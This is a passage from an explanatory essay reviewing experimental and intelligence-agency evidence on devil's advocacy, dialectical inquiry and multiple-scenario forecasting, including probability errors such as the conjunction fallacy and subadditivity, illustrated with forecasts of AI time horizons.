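| Devil's advocacy | The expert's advice, plus "This ignores how quickly the company sells its stock, and the expert gives no evidence for relying on assets." |
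| Both combined | The expert's advice, the counter-plan and the criticism |

In this example, the counter-plan makes things worse. A participant who picks either prediction is wrong, and one who averages them gets 19, which is further from the truth than the expert's prediction. If the counter-plan's prediction had been 10, the average would have been right. An alternative helps in this way when it errs in the opposite direction from the original, but building it on opposite assumptions doesn't guarantee that.

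Schwenk and Cosier gave a similar explanation after testing 96 undergraduates. They thought a counter-plan encourages people to choose between two sets of assumptions, while criticism encourages them to look at the data and form their own assumptions.

Simko describes an earlier experiment in which Cosier separated the effect of disagreement from the rest of the method. Cosier had 84 MBA students make three sets of predictions, some with conflicting advice and some with advice that mostly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not significantly change their accuracy. A forecasting team that feels it has learned a lot from two opposing views may therefore be no more accurate.

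In a 1982 prediction experiment by Schwenk, students who received the plan with only criticism did better than those who received only a counter-plan or unchallenged expert advice. So did students who received both criticism and a counter-plan. This supports Cosier's argument. Adding criticism to a counter-plan improved predictions, while Simko reports no further gain from adding a counter-plan to criticism.

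Chanin and Shapiro, two management researchers who favoured dialectical methods, objected that criticism had always been part of dialectical inquiry. They argued that the earlier experiments had left out this essential part, and that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel" by putting it back. But even if the combined condition is real dialectical inquiry, it seems to have done no better than criticism alone.

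In *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (1982), Chanin and Shapiro acknowledge that dialectical inquiry had performed worse than devil's advocacy and expert advice in Cosier's laboratory studies, or at best equally well. Those studies included the 1978 experiment on prediction accuracy and *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980). In the 1980 study, Cosier found no significant difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy overall, but how well people did with dialectical inquiry depended on the context of the decision.

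Cosier and colleagues got a clearer result from a business simulation in which 108 undergraduates each ran an imaginary shop selling two products. Over eight rounds, the students set prices, advertising, promotions and the mix of products. They didn't know that the researchers had put them in three different kinds of market. After the second round, some students began receiving a plan from an expert, some a plan and a counter-plan, and some a plan and a critique. A control group got no advice. Students with a critique made more profit than those with a counter-plan or an unchallenged plan in all three markets, but they made more profit than the control group in only two.

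### What the prediction task leaves out

Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that biases in the task could have affected the earlier results. Their own experiment suggested that the order in which people receive the material might matter. If so, people using dialectical inquiry might get different results depending on whether they read the plan or the counter-plan first. Koriat and colleagues had already seen something similar, when writing a supporting reason seemed to weaken the effect of writing an opposing one.

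Participants in the prediction task also don't argue with anybody. They read two or three short documents and write down a number, whereas Mitroff had a heated debate in mind. Cosier and Aplin's United Way experiment didn't involve debate either, since they sent their planners the material by post. Judges gave the reports written with dialectical inquiry consistently low ratings and thought they took too few risks. But only about eight planners used each method, and each worked alone.

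The results also depend on how good the expert is, which the researcher controls. Criticism is most useful when a plan rests on a false assumption. When the plan is right, criticism can only have no effect or lead people away from it. If devil's advocacy beats expert advice in an experiment, that partly reflects how often the expert was wrong. Forecasters deciding whether to appoint a critic need to know how often their own first forecasts are wrong, and in which direction.

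Finally, the task has a stable rule and quick feedback, so someone who distrusts both the plan and the counter-plan can ignore them and learn from the results. Someone forecasting METR's time horizon for December 2027 gets only one result, years after making the forecast, and by then the relation between the cues and the outcome may have changed. Criticism that prompts people to re-examine the data is probably less useful when they have little data.

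### Groups that could argue

In a later study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students discuss a business case. They assigned each group to use dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members try to agree. Judges who taught or studied management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

Groups using either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry, the counter-plan method, was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. This is the counter-plan's best result in the group experiments, and it makes sense, because people have to identify a plan's assumptions before they can write another plan on opposite ones. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting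 of their group's decision.

A follow-up with the same design compared each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy outperformed even their best member, while consensus groups did not significantly outperform even their average member. Averaging can give groups of forecasters a similar advantage, but these groups wrote recommendations, which can't be averaged, so their advantage must have come from the discussion.

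Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, then tested middle managers who were being promoted quickly and were involved in strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again beat consensus but did not differ in effectiveness. Simko tested managers, undergraduates and MBA students in a computer game about running a company. Dialectical inquiry also outperformed consensus in that study, but it had no devil's advocacy groups.

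In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on an expert. Criticism led to more alternatives than a method that supplies one, which is a little surprising. A ready-made counter-plan may make people feel they have already covered the alternatives, while a group whose only plan has just been criticised needs to find another.

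Other experiments found no benefit from either method. In *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* (2002), Robertson divided 72 undergraduates into twelve groups and found no significant differences in decision quality, conflict or commitment to the decision. With only four groups per method, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), Fjermestad found that online groups using dialectical inquiry made no better decisions than those using a constructive form of consensus.

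The group experiments used consensus as their baseline, unlike the prediction experiments. Beating consensus could mean that structured conflict helps, or just that groups do better with a procedure than without one. The ratings are also a weakness, because people told to write down their assumptions will produce reports with more assumptions, and judges may prefer those reports whether or not the recommendations would have worked. None of these groups made predictions that could be checked against what later happened.

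### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines studies statistically, usually by converting their results to a common scale and giving larger studies more weight. This helps when experiments are small, because several differences that aren't significant separately may be convincing together. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), Schwenk used this method to settle a dispute about what the strategic-management experiments had shown, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review that hadn't combined them statistically.

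In a second meta-analysis, published in 1990, Schwenk found that devil's advocacy was more effective than unchallenged expert advice. Dialectical inquiry was not shown to be better than expert advice on ill-structured tasks, where people have to decide what the problem is before they can solve it. Neither method was shown to be better than the other.

Devil's advocacy did significantly better than the expert and dialectical inquiry didn't, but this doesn't mean that devil's advocacy beat dialectical inquiry. If one method has a moderate effect and the other a slightly smaller one, the first can be statistically significant while the second isn't, even though the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The case for devil's advocacy is that it has better evidence behind it and takes less work. Forecasting AI is about as ill-structured as tasks get, so dialectical inquiry's weak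 result on ill-structured tasks is discouraging for anyone hoping that one well-made alternative will be enough.

Researchers haven't always described the evidence this way. Five years after the second meta-analysis, Valacich and Schwenk wrote that past research had shown that groups performed better with either method than with expert-based approaches. Reviewers of intelligence techniques have also been fairly positive about devil's advocacy. Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, for example, found moderate to strong evidence for it.

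*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), the most complete review, covers 52 studies over fifty years. Case studies and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad found that it matters whether people actively take part in the conflict or passively receive the material. Unlike the experiments, the field studies also involved managers leading real decisions.

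Dialectical inquiry may work better in real organisations because the people there know the subject and care about the result. But the executives at the company where Mason worked were already divided, so the counter-plan had powerful supporters from the start. Consultants may also be more likely to write up their successes. The experiments are better evidence about the methods themselves, although they mostly tested students who had just been given the problem.

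### Does the critic have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has compared assigned critics with people who really disagree with the group. In an early experiment, an assigned critic seemed to make people think mainly of ways to support their original view. If that happens in a forecasting team, the team may become more confident in a forecast that hasn't improved, and believe the forecast has passed a serious test.

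That experiment left open what the critics believed. Later, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. People knew that the first advocate really agreed with the assigned position, knew that the second disagreed with it, and didn't know what the third believed. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere minority led to better results than all three kinds of advocate.

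The first condition is the most interesting because that advocate believed what they were arguing, and everyone knew it. The assigned role itself seems to have weakened the effect. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument as part of an exercise, or may see no point in trying to persuade someone whose job is to keep objecting.

Nemeth argues in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) that sincere dissent makes people search for more information and consider more alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong. Nemeth also says that organisations favour devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry because they hope for the same effect without the conflict and dislike that real disagreement can cause. However, a dissenter who is wrong might make a group think harder and still move its probability estimate in the wrong direction.

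For a team that has put the METR question at 80%, this suggests finding a colleague who independently arrived at 30% and asking them to explain why, without announcing them as the devil's advocate. That colleague would probably also have a view of what will happen instead, such as slower growth or a gap in METR's testing. Because a sincere dissenter can provide both criticism and an alternative, an experiment in which sincere dissent helps doesn't show whether the criticism or the alternative was responsible.

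### One counter-plan is not several futures

Even a perfect test of dialectical inquiry would only partly answer the question about the multiple-scenario method, because people choose the counter-plan for its opposition to the original plan, whether or not it is likely. In Hirt and Markman's study, baseball fans thought more widely after explaining how a plausible rival could win, but explaining an implausible win by the Marlins did little. A counter-plan chosen mainly because it opposes the plan could easily be just as implausible and have as little effect.

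Dialectical inquiry also normally ends with a synthesis, a single plan that combines the best parts of both sides, whereas a forecaster using several futures would keep each possibility and decide how likely it is. Suppose one side expects METR's time horizon to reach 350 hours by the end of 2027 and the other expects 100. They might compromise on about 200, which neither side thinks is the most likely result and which would put the chance of "yes" on the 200-hour question at about 50%. If the forecaster keeps both futures and the faster one seems three times as likely, that chance should be well above 50%.

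Chanin and Shapiro ran an experiment that came closer to using several futures. They divided about 200 business students into 51 teams of roughly four, and each team ran a company in a computer game for three simulated years. In the dialectical teams, three vice-presidents separately wrote conflicting plans from the same data, using different assumptions about the market. Each presented a plan for three or four minutes, then the team discussed the strengths and weaknesses of all three and agreed on a final plan. Other teams wrote one plan and criticised it, and control teams worked however they liked.

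The teams with three plans sold about 6% more units than the teams with one criticised plan and made each unit for slightly less ($27.64 against $28.80). But Chanin and Shapiro found no consistent, statistically significant advantage for three plans over one across their performance measures. The teams with three plans had a clearer advantage over the control teams, which had no set procedure, with an average return on investment of 14.4% compared with 12.2%.

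The game calculated profits and sales directly, so these results don't rely on judges' opinions. But Chanin and Shapiro assigned whole classes to each method, and teams seem to have competed only against others using the same method. If the teams in one class avoided a price war, all of them could have made more money without planning any better. The students also never gave a probability to any of the three plans, so we can't tell whether comparing the plans made them better at judging which set of assumptions was right.

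## When do more scenarios make the probabilities worse?

People make two common errors when they put probabilities on several imagined futures. They tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, although extra detail can only make it less likely. And when they judge several outcomes one at a time, the probabilities often add up to more than 100%.

### Why detail misleads

The conjunction fallacy is rating a detailed story as more likely than a simpler claim it contains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstrations in 1983. In one, they asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the probability of the break alone, while others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, even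 though a break could also happen without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

For any two events, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

which can't be larger than P(A). Suppose a forecaster imagines that AI agents take over most of the coding at a leading company by mid-2027 (80%), that the company then uses them to find a better way of training models (60%), and that the resulting model passes 200 hours on METR's test before the end of the year (70%). If each percentage assumes the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34%. It may feel likelier than that, because each step makes the next one believable. The bare claim that some model will pass 200 hours has to be at least as likely as the story, since it covers the story and every other way of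 getting there.

Writing the story can still improve the forecast. A forecaster who realises while writing it that AI agents might improve training has found a new route to "yes", and should probably raise the probability of "yes". The mistake is to confuse the probability of the story with the probability of the outcome. In a table of futures, the figure for a stall has to cover every way progress could stall. If the forecaster considers only the written version, in which investors cut spending and new training methods stop producing gains, the same 10% could be too high for that story and too low for a stall in general.

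### When the parts add up to more than the whole

When people judge the parts of an outcome separately, their probabilities often add up to more than the probability they would give the whole, an error called subadditivity. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

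Let s(A) be how strong the evidence for outcome A seems, and s(not A) how strong the evidence for everything else seems. In the theory, the probability a person gives to A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Windschitl and Chambers explain in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* that people often underrate s(not A), the support for A not happening, when "not A" lumps several outcomes together. The usual explanation is that people notice outcomes less when they are grouped under "everything else" than when they are listed.

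Suppose four possible outcomes have equally strong evidence, so each has a support of 1. Someone who gives each outcome's three rivals their full weight compares 1 with 3 and gives each outcome a probability of 25%, for a total of 100%. If the three rivals seem to have a support of only 2 when lumped together, each probability becomes 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the total is 133%. With only two outcomes, there are no rivals to lump together, so the theory implies that the two probabilities will sum to 100%.

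Tversky and Koehler tested this on 196 Stanford undergraduates. Each took the last digit of their phone number and estimated what percentage of married couples in the United States had exactly that many children. The researchers promised $10 to each of the three most accurate students. The average estimates for zero to nine children added up to 199%. Separate judgments can therefore inflate a total even when nobody writes a scenario or imagines anything vivid.

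The probabilities can also add up to less than 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and they note earlier evidence that totals can fall short even with two outcomes. Their theory extends support theory to cover both errors.

Tversky and Koehler also found that breaking an outcome into its parts raises its judged probability, while breaking up the alternatives lowers it. Adding scenarios can therefore push a forecast in either direction. Suppose someone expects "yes" on the 200-hour question. Working out three ways for the horizon to stay below 200 hours will probably lower their forecast. If they instead work out three ways for it to pass 200 hours, their forecast will probably rise, though they may feel just as open-minded.

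### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran two experiments that tried scenario exercises on people whose jobs involved political and economic forecasting. The experiments were part of a much larger project, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), the project recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003.

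Tetlock placed these experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and are more willing to see the case for opposing outcomes. Foxes usually forecast more accurately. A scenario exercise seems likely to make hedgehogs think more like foxes, so one might expect it to help.

One exercise was about whether Canada would break up and the other about the future of Japan's economy. Tetlock compared specialists with "dilettantes", professionals judging a subject outside their own field.

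In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise that first asked participants whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1.0, as they should. The exercise then divided the question into many more specific futures, which combined election results for the separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of ill feeling. Participants gave each of these a probability, and the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for foxes.

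Tetlock's explanation, quoted by Econlib (2006), is that people get drawn into more and more specific possibilities. They imagine that Quebec leaves Canada, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus." According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario had a larger effect on specialists than on dilettantes, and the effect was also larger when the scenario involved change or was more detailed.

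Probabilities that total 1.58 are wrong however events turn out, but whether the exercise made forecasts less accurate depends on what happened later. Econlib reports that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Making the totals add up to 1 didn't solve this. LeCompte writes that hedgehogs who saw their mistake tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins adds that, after this correction, the foxes were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs.

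An invented example shows how the damage can remain even after the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%. A fox starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After picturing several kinds of break-up, the fox gives them 78% in total, but still gives 80% to Canada staying together. Dividing both by 1.58 leaves 51% for staying together and 49% for a break-up. Canada stayed together, so the fox's Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.49, about the same as a 50% forecast would have scored.

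The scenarios seem to have hurt foxes' forecasts more because foxes took them seriously. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada will stay united can dismiss the idea of Alberta drawing closer to the United States as silly, which helped in this case. Foxes could see how each story might happen, and the stories still seemed somewhat plausible to them when they corrected their probability totals. Foxes probably also had less to gain because they already tended to consider alternatives, much like Hirt and Markman's control groups.

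The same openness also led to errors in judging the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone differently, while foxes were more receptive. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock had experts imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and foxes made the largest errors. But scenario exercises about the past also partly corrected hindsight bias, bringing experts' memories of their own forecasts closer to what they had predicted.

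The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on totals, and LeCompte calls it limited. It covers two topics, and the outcome of one was close. Quebec voted against separation in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a forecaster who thought a break-up quite likely wasn't obviously wrong. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, cite both experiments as evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy, but add that intelligence agencies don't use scenarios to predict.

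The effect of adding scenarios also depends on the direction of people's existing errors. Experts in Tetlock's project already tended to overestimate the chance of change, so an exercise that made change seem more likely pushed them further from the truth. Some AI forecasters have recently underestimated change instead. Cotra's forecast of time horizons, for example, was too conservative, and a few vivid stories about rapid progress might have improved it by accident.

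It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from imagining the futures, because the people who did so also had to give many more separate probabilities. The Stanford students' totals exceeded 100% by even more, without any stories. A forecaster can keep the total at 100% by dividing it between two broad outcomes and then dividing each share again, but could still give too large a share to a vivid story.

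A team could also cover several futures by asking people who already believe in different ones, so nobody has to convince themselves of a future they find far-fetched. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast. The team's average probabilities will add up to 100% if each person's do.

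### What far-fetched alternatives do

Sets of scenarios sometimes include a future that hardly anyone believes in, perhaps to broaden people's thinking. Adding it should lower the probability of the favourite slightly or leave it unchanged. In six experiments, Windschitl and Chambers found that adding implausible alternatives, which they call duds, often made people more confident in the favourite.

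In the first experiment, 44 students read about invented surveys. One survey had asked children to name their favourite dinner, and the students rated how likely it was that pizza had come first. Some saw only pizza and hamburger on the list, while others also saw two unlikely answers, eggplant Parmesan and grilled fish. On average across ten such questions, students rated the favoured answer as more likely when the list included the unlikely ones. In the second experiment, other students answered the same questions by making an imaginary bet of up to $5 or giving a percentage.

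Two later experiments used raffles, so the researchers knew the true chance of winning. In one raffle, the participant held 39 tickets and the only rival held 31. Adding two players with 2 and 3 tickets cut the participant's chance from 55.7% to 52.0%, but participants felt more optimistic.

| Task and type of answer | Without duds | With duds |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, rating from "extremely unlikely" (1) to "extremely likely" (11) | 8.55 | 9.37 |
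| Surveys, imaginary bet | $3.36 | $3.77 |
| Surveys, percentage | 67.3% | 68.6% (no reliable difference) |
| Raffles, gut feeling from 1 to 9 | 6.09 | 6.46 |
| Raffles, unlabelled scale between "extremely unlikely" and "extremely likely", with 3 seconds to look (converted to 0–100) | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Raffles, percentage, with no time limit | 55.6% | 51.8% |

Windschitl and Chambers think that people compare the favourite with each rival in turn, and that a few very weak rivals ("duds") make it look strong. In another experiment that supports this, 38 students rated items such as foods and shoe brands against all others of their kind. They rated the favourite more highly if they had just read a list that included duds. The effect requires very weak rivals. Adding mediocre players, who held more tickets than the duds, to a raffle did not make people reliably more optimistic.

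People who gave percentages seem to have thought more about how probabilities work. In the last row of the table, adding duds lowered their estimates by 3.8 points, while the true chance fell by 5.1. But giving percentages may not fully protect people from error. In Hirt and colleagues' study, explaining a Clippers win raised basketball fans' estimates for Portland, though working out an explanation is different from seeing a weak option on a list.

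For AI forecasts, this is a reason to ask for numbers and allow enough time. The effect may matter even more for people who read scenarios without giving probabilities. Suppose officials read a report with one moderate future and three wild ones, then decide how much to spend preparing for the moderate one. Their decision is more like the students' bets than the students' percentages, so the wild futures could make the moderate one feel safer than it is.

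### What normalisation can repair

Suppose a forecaster judges four futures for AI separately, giving a 30% chance that AI progress stalls, 50% that it continues steadily, 35% that it becomes faster, and 15% that AI systems take over much of AI research and speed it up. These probabilities sum to 130%, so the forecaster normalises them by dividing each by 1.3. The table also gives the Brier score for each possible result, which is the sum of the squared errors for the four futures.

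| Future | Raw weight | Normalised | Score if it happens, raw | Score if it happens, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 30% | 23% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Steady progress | 50% | 38.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Faster progress | 35% | 27% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AI-driven research speed-up | 15% | 11.5% | 1.19 | 1.06 |

A forecaster can't plan sensibly with probabilities that add up to 130%. Normalisation makes them usable by dividing each one by the total. This improves the score in three of the four cases, but makes it slightly worse if progress is steady. Subtracting 7.5 points from each probability would also bring the total to 100%, and would improve the score by about 0.02 whichever future happened. Neither correction is always better. Dividing makes sense if the forecaster overestimated every probability by the same proportion, rather than by the same number of points, in which case subtracting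 does.

Vivid stories are unlikely to do either. Suppose the forecaster would have given the four futures 25%, 50%, 20% and 5% before writing about them. Steady progress was dull to write about and stayed at 50%, but the stall rose to 30% and the two more exciting futures rose to 35% and 15%. These add up to 130%, and scaling them back to 100% gives 23%, 38.5%, 27% and 11.5%. The research speed-up still has more than twice its original probability, and steady progress has lost the most. If the original probabilities were sensible, the forecaster would do better to go back to them, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

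This may be why normalisation worked better in Sieck and colleagues' experiment. The students hadn't written a long story about either answer, so there was less reason for one answer's probability to be much more inflated than the other's. Mellers and colleagues warned forecasters about totals above 100% in their scenario training, but a forecaster can correct the total and still have the proportions wrong.

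A total of 130% can also mean that the futures overlap. If AI-driven research is one of the ways progress could become faster, the forecaster may have counted the same possibility twice. Normalising would hide that mistake, while defining the two futures so that only one can happen would fix it. This problem is likely when forecasters borrow planning scenarios, which, as Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) points out, are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

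Normalising the probabilities also doesn't reveal a missing future. Suppose none of the four descriptions allows for governments halting the largest training runs, and this outcome deserves 15%. The original four should then share the remaining 85%, or about 20%, 33%, 23% and 10% if their proportions stay the same. A forecaster couldn't have spotted the gap from the original numbers, even if they had summed to 100% from the start.

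Adding "something else" to the list covers futures that are missing from it, but support theory suggests that people will give this category too low a probability, because a heading that names no particular event brings few events to mind. A forecaster can cover every outcome by defining the futures as ranges of something measurable, such as a METR time horizon at the end of 2027 of under 50 hours, from 50 up to 200, or 200 and above. If an unforeseen government halt occurs, the resulting time horizon still falls into one of the ranges, although the forecaster may have given that range too low a probability.

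## What do evaluations in intelligence agencies show?

Intelligence agencies that teach these methods have rarely checked whether either one reliably improves forecasts. They would be a good place to check, because their analysts forecast for a living on questions as messy as those about AI.

### How analysts learn the two methods

*Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the technique, lists the critic's first steps. The critic sets out the team's main judgment and the assumptions and evidence behind it, then picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, including unstated ones. The critic then checks the information for doubtful validity, possible deception and major gaps.

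The summary recommends this when analysts strongly agree on an important question, when they have worked on it for a long time, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. It also mentions managers who want to reaffirm a team's confidence in its judgment, which is a risky reason because weak criticism can easily miss a forecast's flaws.

In the CIA's primer, the devil's advocate also builds the best possible case for an alternative explanation. On the 200-hour question, the advocate would have to argue that METR's time horizon will stay below 200 hours and explain why. This is closer to dialectical inquiry than to the devil's advocacy in most of the business-school experiments, where a critic could stop at finding faults. Results for one version of devil's advocacy may therefore not hold for the other.

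The agencies call their multiple-scenario method alternative futures analysis. It often begins with a group brainstorming the forces that could drive events. Traditionally, analysts then choose two drivers and combine their extremes to get four futures. For AI, the drivers might be how much investors spend and whether new training methods keep working, so in one of the four futures investors would spend heavily but new methods would stop working. Analysts work out how each future could come about and list indicators, observable signs that it is emerging. *Alternative Futures Analysis*, from the same set of online summaries, recommends developing all the futures in parallel so that the first doesn't anchor the rest.

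Artner and colleagues report that many scenario experts outside government oppose assigning probabilities to scenarios, because probabilities divert attention from futures that seem less likely but are still plausible. Some intelligence analysts agree, while others think policymakers need them.

### From the 1973 war to Iraq

Much of the agencies' interest in devil's advocacy stems from Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. According to the software blog Sierra Softworks (2021), an Israeli commission recommended a special unit tied to military intelligence but not reporting to it. The unit examines unlikely scenarios, questions military intelligence's assumptions and sometimes presents counter-proposals.

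Little is known about how well the unit has worked. In 1985, the CIA's journal reprinted an Israeli article on how the unit operated and why its supporters thought it succeeded, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often its challenges were right. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) begins with Israeli intelligence's apparent failure to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023. The unit could still have been useful despite that failure, since it may have prevented other mistakes, and a critic can give a good warning that nobody acts on.

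American analysts had also misjudged the situation in 1973. In a joint intelligence report two days before the attack, they called a major war unlikely in the immediate future. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted any consensus to be challenged automatically, and his staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Most of the current and former intelligence managers they then interviewed opposed making the role permanent.

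Some thought that role-playing would push the critic into more and more extreme positions. One senior officer asked what analysts could do with a devil's advocate's position other than ask policymakers to worry about it. Criticism without probabilities does have this problem, because readers learn that a forecast might be wrong but not how likely that is. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

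A compromise proposed in 1975 would have appointed an advocate only for papers that were unusually significant, controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. In 1982 a CIA review panel called the technique's record mixed, but thought it might have substantial value and suggested trying it on one or two subjects.

In 1976 the government tried something closer to a counter-plan, setting outside experts (Team B) against the agencies' own analysts (Team A) on three questions about Soviet forces. The teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked together constructively. The Team B that studied Soviet objectives wrote a long polemic against the analysts, which someone soon leaked. Its members sincerely disagreed with the official view, so sincere dissent isn't always useful.

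Structured techniques became much more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law required American agencies to carry out alternative analysis, and other Western countries made similar reforms. The techniques appealed to reformers because they targeted the mistakes investigators kept finding, such as settling on the first plausible explanation or predicting a single outcome.

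Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook on the techniques, defended them by arguing that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to reduce a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. Face validity is a good reason to test a technique, but it can't replace testing. Tetlock's scenario exercises also targeted a proven problem, but they seem to have made some experts less accurate.

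### Sixty-three intelligence products

In 2016, Artner and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a pilot study of how often analysts used structured techniques and what difference this made. They read CIA assessments posted in July 2014 and papers posted that month from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint judgments for the US agencies. They also read a random sample of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) documents from 2013 on four issues.

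| Sample | Products | Used a structured technique | Used alternative scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| CIA and DIA documents | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 18 (29%) | 10 |

The true share may be higher, since analysts can use a technique without mentioning it. None of the 18 products is described as using devil's advocacy, though one used two opposing teams. The pilot therefore can't be used to compare the two methods.

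Products that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. Products written without one mostly relied on the assumption that current trends would continue. This is weaker evidence for the techniques than it sounds, because a paper containing several scenarios covers several outcomes by definition. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, and may have done so for questions that already had many plausible answers.

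RAND's reviewers judged the papers against the agencies' own standards for good analysis, except the one for accuracy. They left that one out because someone would have to establish what really happened, and because a simple count of correct forecasts rewards analysts who stick to easy questions. The agencies' own evaluation programmes didn't assess accuracy either.

Many of the scenario papers were also hard to learn from. Most of those in the 2013 sample didn't explain where their scenarios came from, and some indicators were too general for anyone to detect or measure. The paper with two teams didn't say whether its authors really disagreed or were just doing an exercise, which matters if Nemeth is right that sincere dissent works better.

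Heuer and Pherson's answer to people who judge scenarios by accuracy was that agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may encounter, not to predict. Artner and colleagues similarly compare analysts to football scouts, who help a coach beat the other team rather than predict who will win.

That is a fair defence of scenarios as a planning tool, but it also means that their popularity in intelligence agencies isn't evidence that they improve forecasts. In practice, planning and forecasting overlap. One CIA paper in the pilot named a most likely outcome for a country and two alternatives, and several others combined a main forecast with scenarios in which it proved wrong. Reviewers could score those main forecasts and compare them with forecasts from papers without scenarios.

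### Where the reviewers disagree

Stephen Coulthart's review of 12 structured techniques favoured devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against several explanations. In a related survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts often told RAND that the techniques took too long, but *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports that time pressure had no significant link with their use and that training made more difference.

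A psychologist's 2023 review of three techniques also found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming, but none for the analysis of competing hypotheses. The support for devil's advocacy draws on business-school research, including Schwenk and Cosier's prediction experiment, so it isn't separate evidence from inside the agencies.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock are much more critical in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018). They raise two problems that affect almost any procedure of this kind. The first is that biases run in two directions. Training warns analysts about overconfidence, but they can also be underconfident, and a method that always lowers confidence will make that worse. The second is noise. Analysts have to make a subjective choice at each step of a procedure, even if breaking a judgment into steps looks objective, and they will choose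 differently from one another.

These problems can affect both methods. A critic nearly always argues against the current forecast, whichever way it is wrong, and a table of futures requires many separate judgments.

Neither favourable review lists alternative futures among the techniques with good evidence. Other than Tetlock's, Artner and colleagues cite no tests of scenarios' accuracy. So although the agencies widely use this form of the multiple-scenario method, nobody seems to have tested whether it makes their own analysts' forecasts more accurate.

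Coulthart's review found that working face to face makes people less creative. Alternative futures analysis often starts with group brainstorming, so a team could ask its members to list possible drivers alone before they meet.

### Weighing several hypotheses at once

Among the methods that researchers have tested for accuracy on intelligence analysts, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the most similar to the multiple-scenario method. Heuer developed it to stop people from favouring one explanation and looking only for evidence that fits it.

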